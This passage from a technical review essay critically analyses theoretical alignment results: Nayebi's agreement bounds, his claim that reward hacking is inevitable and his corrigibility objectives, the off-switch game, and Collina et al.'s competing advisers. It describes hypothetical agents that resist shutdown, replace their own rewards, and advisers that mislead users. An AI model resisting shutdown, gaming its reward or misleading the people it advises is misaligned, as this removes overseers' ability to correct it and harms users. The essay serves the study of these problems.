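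He also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, in at most about

M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages,

again times a constant. The agents pass their estimates around, and as long as they disagree, at least one of them can draw a finer distinction between states after roughly N messages. Each of the N agents can do this fewer than D times, which accounts for the N²·D in the first term. By then the agents have found a common prior, and Aaronson's method does the rest. The dependence on D is therefore the price of starting from different priors.

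For 10 values, 5 agents, 1,000 states and ε = δ = 0.1, the lower bound is about 830 bits, while the procedure may take 780 billion messages. Nayebi proves a lower bound that also grows with D for a narrower class of methods, in which no message may shift the agents' beliefs too abruptly and the agents must first construct a common prior in a particular way. If their priors start far apart, this bound is about 250,000 bits in the example, which matches the first term of the upper bound. Nayebi calls the bounds tight up to polynomial terms, but in this example the polynomial term accounts for nearly all of the 780 billion messages.

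### Agents that have to estimate by sampling

Real agents can't calculate these expected values exactly. Nayebi assumes that bounded agents can evaluate an objective at a given state and draw a random state from another agent's prior. Both operations take time, typically more for humans than for machines. Messages also contain some random noise. To interpret a message, an agent has to estimate what the others would have sent in other states. It does this by building a tree of samples with B branches at each node, and the tree gets deeper as the conversation goes on.

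Theorem 2 gives an upper bound on the running time. For agents that already have a common prior, the bound is proportional to

M · T · B^(9M²N⁷/(δε)²),

where T is the time all the agents together need for one sample and one evaluation each, and B is at least 40/ε. Finding the common prior adds a term that is exponential in D. Suppose two agents have a common prior and one value to agree on, and they tolerate ε = δ = 1/2. With B = 100, the exponent is 18,432, so the bound is 10³⁶⁸⁶⁴ times T. Nayebi also analyses agents that have to be nearly indistinguishable from ideal reasoners. In an equally undemanding case, his bound is a number with about 19 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has 80.

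These figures are upper limits on the time one procedure takes, so they don't show that bounded agents need close to that much time. Ideal agents with the same tolerances would need at most about 8 messages, times a constant, and another procedure might let bounded agents come much closer to that.

### In what sense reward hacking is "inevitable"

Proposition 5 gives a lower bound on the number of samples bounded agents need. For any sampling-tree procedure, there is a task and a pair of priors, differing by a small amount ν, for which the procedure must draw about 1/ν samples before the first message. The difference between the priors lies in a very rare state. If ν is about e^(−D), the agents need about e^D samples, which is 485 million for D = 20 and 5 × 10²¹ for D = 50.

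Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" for bounded agents in large state spaces. He proves only that, however many samples the agents can take, some disagreement is too rare for them to find reliably. No agent in the theorem chooses actions, so the theorem doesn't show that an AI system would reach the rare state or exploit it. Reaching and exploiting it requires an optimiser strong enough to seek out the error, as in the theorems on proxy goals.

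The hidden disagreement is also very small by the framework's own standard. If neither agent has private evidence, priors that differ by ν lead to expected values that differ by at most ν, because objectives lie between 0 and 1. With D = 20, the difference is about two billionths, so the agents agree to within any practical ε before they exchange any messages. A rare state can still be a catastrophe, but it barely changes an average over all states. Nayebi notes that the objective can describe rare events instead, and designers who worry about catastrophes would have to choose such an objective.

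The needle's rarity was also chosen for the proof. If 1,000 states are equally likely, about 4,600 random draws give a 99% chance of seeing any particular one.

These lower bounds show that some hard case exists. Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for ideal reasoners, it can only be harder for real ones. This holds for the hard case, but ordinary cases may be much easier. Human values are probably related to one another, so an agent that learns one also learns something about the rest. Language models also learn from trillions of words of human text before anyone starts to correct them. That text counts as communication, so the lower bound still applies, but the text may already have supplied most of the bits. It is least informative about situations that people have rarely or never written about, which is where a needle could be.

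Nayebi advises testing the parts of the state space that matter most for safety instead of sampling evenly. If testers can list 1,000 dangerous situations and try each one, it doesn't matter how rare these are in normal use, and the remaining risk is in situations nobody thought to list.

An AI system could also avoid the work of reaching agreement by deferring to a person. If it adopted the person's estimates, it would need only one message per value. Nayebi's definition doesn't count this as agreement, because it requires every agent to calculate with its own prior. But designers may not need agreement if the system lets people overrule it.

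### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot with a plan has three options. It can disable its off switch and carry out the plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for her decision is worth 6 if she always decides correctly, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot waits as long as e is below 40%. If the robot were 95% sure that the plan is good, acting would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10e, so it would wait only if e were below 5%. The robot waits because it is uncertain and treats her decision as evidence, so it becomes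 less willing to wait as it grows more confident.

A plain maximiser of a fixed reward has even less reason to accept shutdown. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, considers an agent that gets a reward of 0 forever once it is off. With γ = 0.99 and an expected reward of 0.6 per step, staying on is worth 60, so the agent doesn't switch off. His Proposition 1 also gives the agent an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. The agent takes it, as the hedonistic chess agent of Everitt and colleagues did. A realistic agent wouldn't take that action, but it would still prefer to stay on.

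Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in all such environments. He uses five criteria for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. Under these criteria, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the shutdown button, doesn't press it itself, builds only successors that also meet the criteria, and otherwise pursues its task.

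*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) constructs a safety layer for utility maximisers and proves that it makes them corrigible in a large class of environments without hostile forces. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI system the primary goal of being turned off, which deliberately breaks the third criterion.

### Five objectives in order of priority

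Nayebi's own proposal replaces the single reward with five objectives.

| Priority | Objective | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2 | Access to the switch | Minus any change in the expected chance that the switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Caution | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, compared with doing nothing |
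| 5 | Task | Usefulness, between −B and B |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the lower objectives makes up for acting without approval. Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough if B = 1. An agent scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1 if it waits for approval but lies, causes the greatest possible side effects and does its task as badly as possible. It scores −7 + 4 + 1 = −2 if it acts without approval but does everything else perfectly. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every optimal agent waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, avoids side effects and does its task as well as it can within those limits.

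This is consistent with the claim that no single reward function works, even though a weighted sum is also a single number, because the sum rewards waiting directly and the new game has no action for replacing rewards. The fourth criterion, on successors, holds by construction because Nayebi requires every new agent to inherit the same objectives.

The agent is rewarded for waiting whatever the overseer decides, so the result holds even if she judges plans badly. Her judgement does affect whether waiting helps her. In one of Nayebi's examples, the task is worth −2 and switching off is worth −1, but a careless overseer approves everything, so she gets −2 even though the agent is perfectly corrigible. Nayebi can guarantee that the agent does no harm on average if the overseer always switches it off when its plan is worse than being off, and if being off is worth at least 0 on average. The overseer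 also has to review every action, since the optimal agent never acts without approval.

The guarantee weakens gradually if the agent is imperfect. Let ε_model be the largest error in its learned objectives and ε_ctrl the amount by which its plan falls short of the best. By Theorem 2, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or causes side effects in one round is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (ε_ctrl + 4·ε_model),

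where the Δs are the margins by which the weights exceed their minimum requirements. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 3 and 1, so errors of 0.01 each give a limit of 12%.

The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the error to be small for every possible history, so a low average error isn't enough.

### Why the guarantee fades over many rounds

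Theorem 3 extends the result to T rounds with discount factor γ. The limit on the probability of at least one failure becomes

C · (ε_ctrl + 4·ε_model/(1−γ)) · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

where C depends on the margins. The limit is proportional to the errors but grows exponentially with the number of rounds. As in Tětek and colleagues' Theorem 7, this is because planning error is measured only at the start.

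The theorem also requires each margin to exceed 2·B_max·γ/(1−γ), where B_max is the largest possible reward in a round, so that later gains can't make it worthwhile for the agent to misbehave now. This requirement can be met only if γ is below 1/11, although Nayebi says that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 in the most favourable case. If m is the smallest margin, the definitions imply that the second, third and fourth weights are at least m and the first is at least 2m. B_max is therefore more than 5m, so the condition can hold only if 10γ/(1−γ) is below 1. An agent with γ = 1/11 gives the next round less than a tenth of the weight of the present one, so the theorem covers only very short-sighted agents. For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards, but he doesn't show how to do this without also shrinking the margins.

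Suppose γ = 0.05, the task is worth between −1 and 1, and the weights are 22, 12, 11, 10 and 0.1, which meet all the conditions. If both errors are 0.001, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.3% for one round and 6% for two. For three rounds the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Keeping the bound below 1% for ten rounds would require a combined error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

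As with self-modifying agents, the guarantee is stronger if the plan is within ε_ctrl of the best at every history, not only at the start. The same argument then limits the probability of failure to 0.3% in each round, so the limit on the total probability grows linearly, to about 3% after ten rounds. Nayebi doesn't prove this version of the result, and it still needs a very small discount factor.

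Two further parts of Theorem 3 give little protection. The first concerns a meter of lost human control that runs from 0 to 1. Even if the agent never fails, the theorem guarantees only that the meter has at most a 96% chance of passing 0.9 within ten rounds. The second guarantees that the agent benefits people if its approved actions are always worth at least B. But B is also the most that any action can be worth, so every approved action would have to be the best possible, and even then the formula allows no error. A more useful guarantee seems possible, because the proof assumes that being off could be worth as much as B. If being off is worth 0, a similar calculation allows small errors whenever approved actions have a positive value.

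Nayebi also proposes that auditors check an agent by simulating it for a fixed number of steps. His definition of a safe agent requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero. But his test passes any agent whose estimated probability is below 25%, so an agent that causes a disaster in one run out of ten would usually pass.

### Advisers with goals of their own

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of the human overseer. It studies a user who consults several AI advisers, none of which shares her goals exactly. Its main assumption, "market alignment", is that some weighted average of the advisers' utility functions, plus a constant, is always within ε of her utility.

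Suppose a doctor consults two advisers, each sponsored by the maker of a different drug. Both want the patient to get better, but each adds 0.3 to its utility if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. If she always prescribes one of the two, the average of the advisers' utilities is her own utility plus 0.15. Adding a constant doesn't affect any choice, so ε = 0.

Competition then protects her. Suppose the advisers mislead her, and she would gain g if either switched to honest advice, with the same effect on her choice whichever one switched. Any sales one sponsor loses go to the other, so the advisers' gains from the switch add up to 2g. At least one of them would gain by becoming honest, so misleading her can't be an equilibrium. In general, she loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser.

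This argument works only if the user learns exactly which action is best, because otherwise her choice might depend on which adviser became honest. Collina and colleagues therefore also analyse a simpler user. She truthfully reports how good she thinks each action is in every round of conversation, then chooses by quantal response, which is the Boltzmann policy with a uniform default and λ in place of β. They note that she may choose this way because of her limits or commit to it deliberately.

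Let A be the number of actions and K the number of rounds, and let δ be the allowed probability that the conversation doesn't bring her estimates and an honest adviser's within ζ of each other. In any equilibrium, she then falls short of what she could achieve with everybody's information by at most

2ε + [2(x + δ) + e^(4λx) − 1 + δ] + ln(A)/λ,

where x = 10·ζ^(1/3) and ζ = √(3A/(Kδ)). The first term comes from the advisers' goals, the bracket from errors in her estimates, and the last from the randomness of her choice. All utilities lie between 0 and 1.

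The table uses two actions, ε = 0, δ = 0.01 and x = 0.002.

| λ | Loss from random choice | Loss from estimates | Total limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.26 | More than 1 |

A more precise user doesn't always get a better guarantee. If λ is large, a tiny difference between two estimates can change her choice completely. It then matters which adviser became honest, and the argument from competition fails.

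The guarantee is also very weak for conversations of realistic length. Reaching x = 0.002 takes about 10²⁵ rounds. Even with the best choice of λ and δ, the formula gives no guarantee until about 10¹⁶ rounds. These numbers come from worst-case steps in the proof. Actual conversations may do much better, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

### When agreement is informative

The theorem also requires the user's information and the advisers' to be substitutes, which means that her own information improves her estimates less if she already knows theirs. Collina and colleagues give the example of two people who see noisy versions of the same signal.

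The following example passes the test. Suppose a treatment is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and the doctor and the adviser each have an independent reading that is right 80% of the time. On its own, the doctor's reading lowers the average squared error of her estimate by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. If she already knows the adviser's reading, her own reading lowers the error by only 0.04.

Other ordinary situations fail. Suppose a patient is allergic to one of two ingredients, and each of two drugs contains one of them. The doctor knows the allergy, and the adviser knows which drug contains which ingredient. Neither fact alone helps identify the safe drug. The doctor's information doesn't reduce the squared error on its own, but reduces it by 0.25 once the adviser's information is known. Both start by estimating a 50% chance that each drug is safe, so they agree immediately and learn nothing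 from repeating their estimates. The doctor picks the safe drug only half the time, although the two of them have enough information between them to identify it. More rounds or a higher λ wouldn't help.

The failure occurs because the doctor reports only how good she thinks each drug is and never mentions the allergy. Collina and colleagues prove that a more capable user does not need the condition. She works out how much each adviser would help her on average, consults only the best one and makes the best possible use of its advice. In equilibrium, she again loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser, but she has to do calculations that the simpler user avoids.

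Market alignment has some experimental support. Collina and colleagues gave a language model 100 variants of a prompt and compared the resulting scores with a target. For film ratings, where the target was the average human rating, the best weighted combination had about 75% less mean squared error than the best single variant. For ethical judgements, the reduction was about 52%, though the target scores also came from a language model. A simple average did poorly. The theorem requires the largest error to be small, but these experiments measured average error.

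Biases that all the advisers share are harder to remove. Suppose each provider assigns an extra 0.2 utility to long conversations because they bring in revenue. Every weighted average of the providers' utilities then contains the same bonus. If the user doesn't care about length and the providers otherwise share her goals, ε is 0.1. Competition could then leave her 0.2 worse off than a perfectly aligned adviser would, however many providers enter the market.
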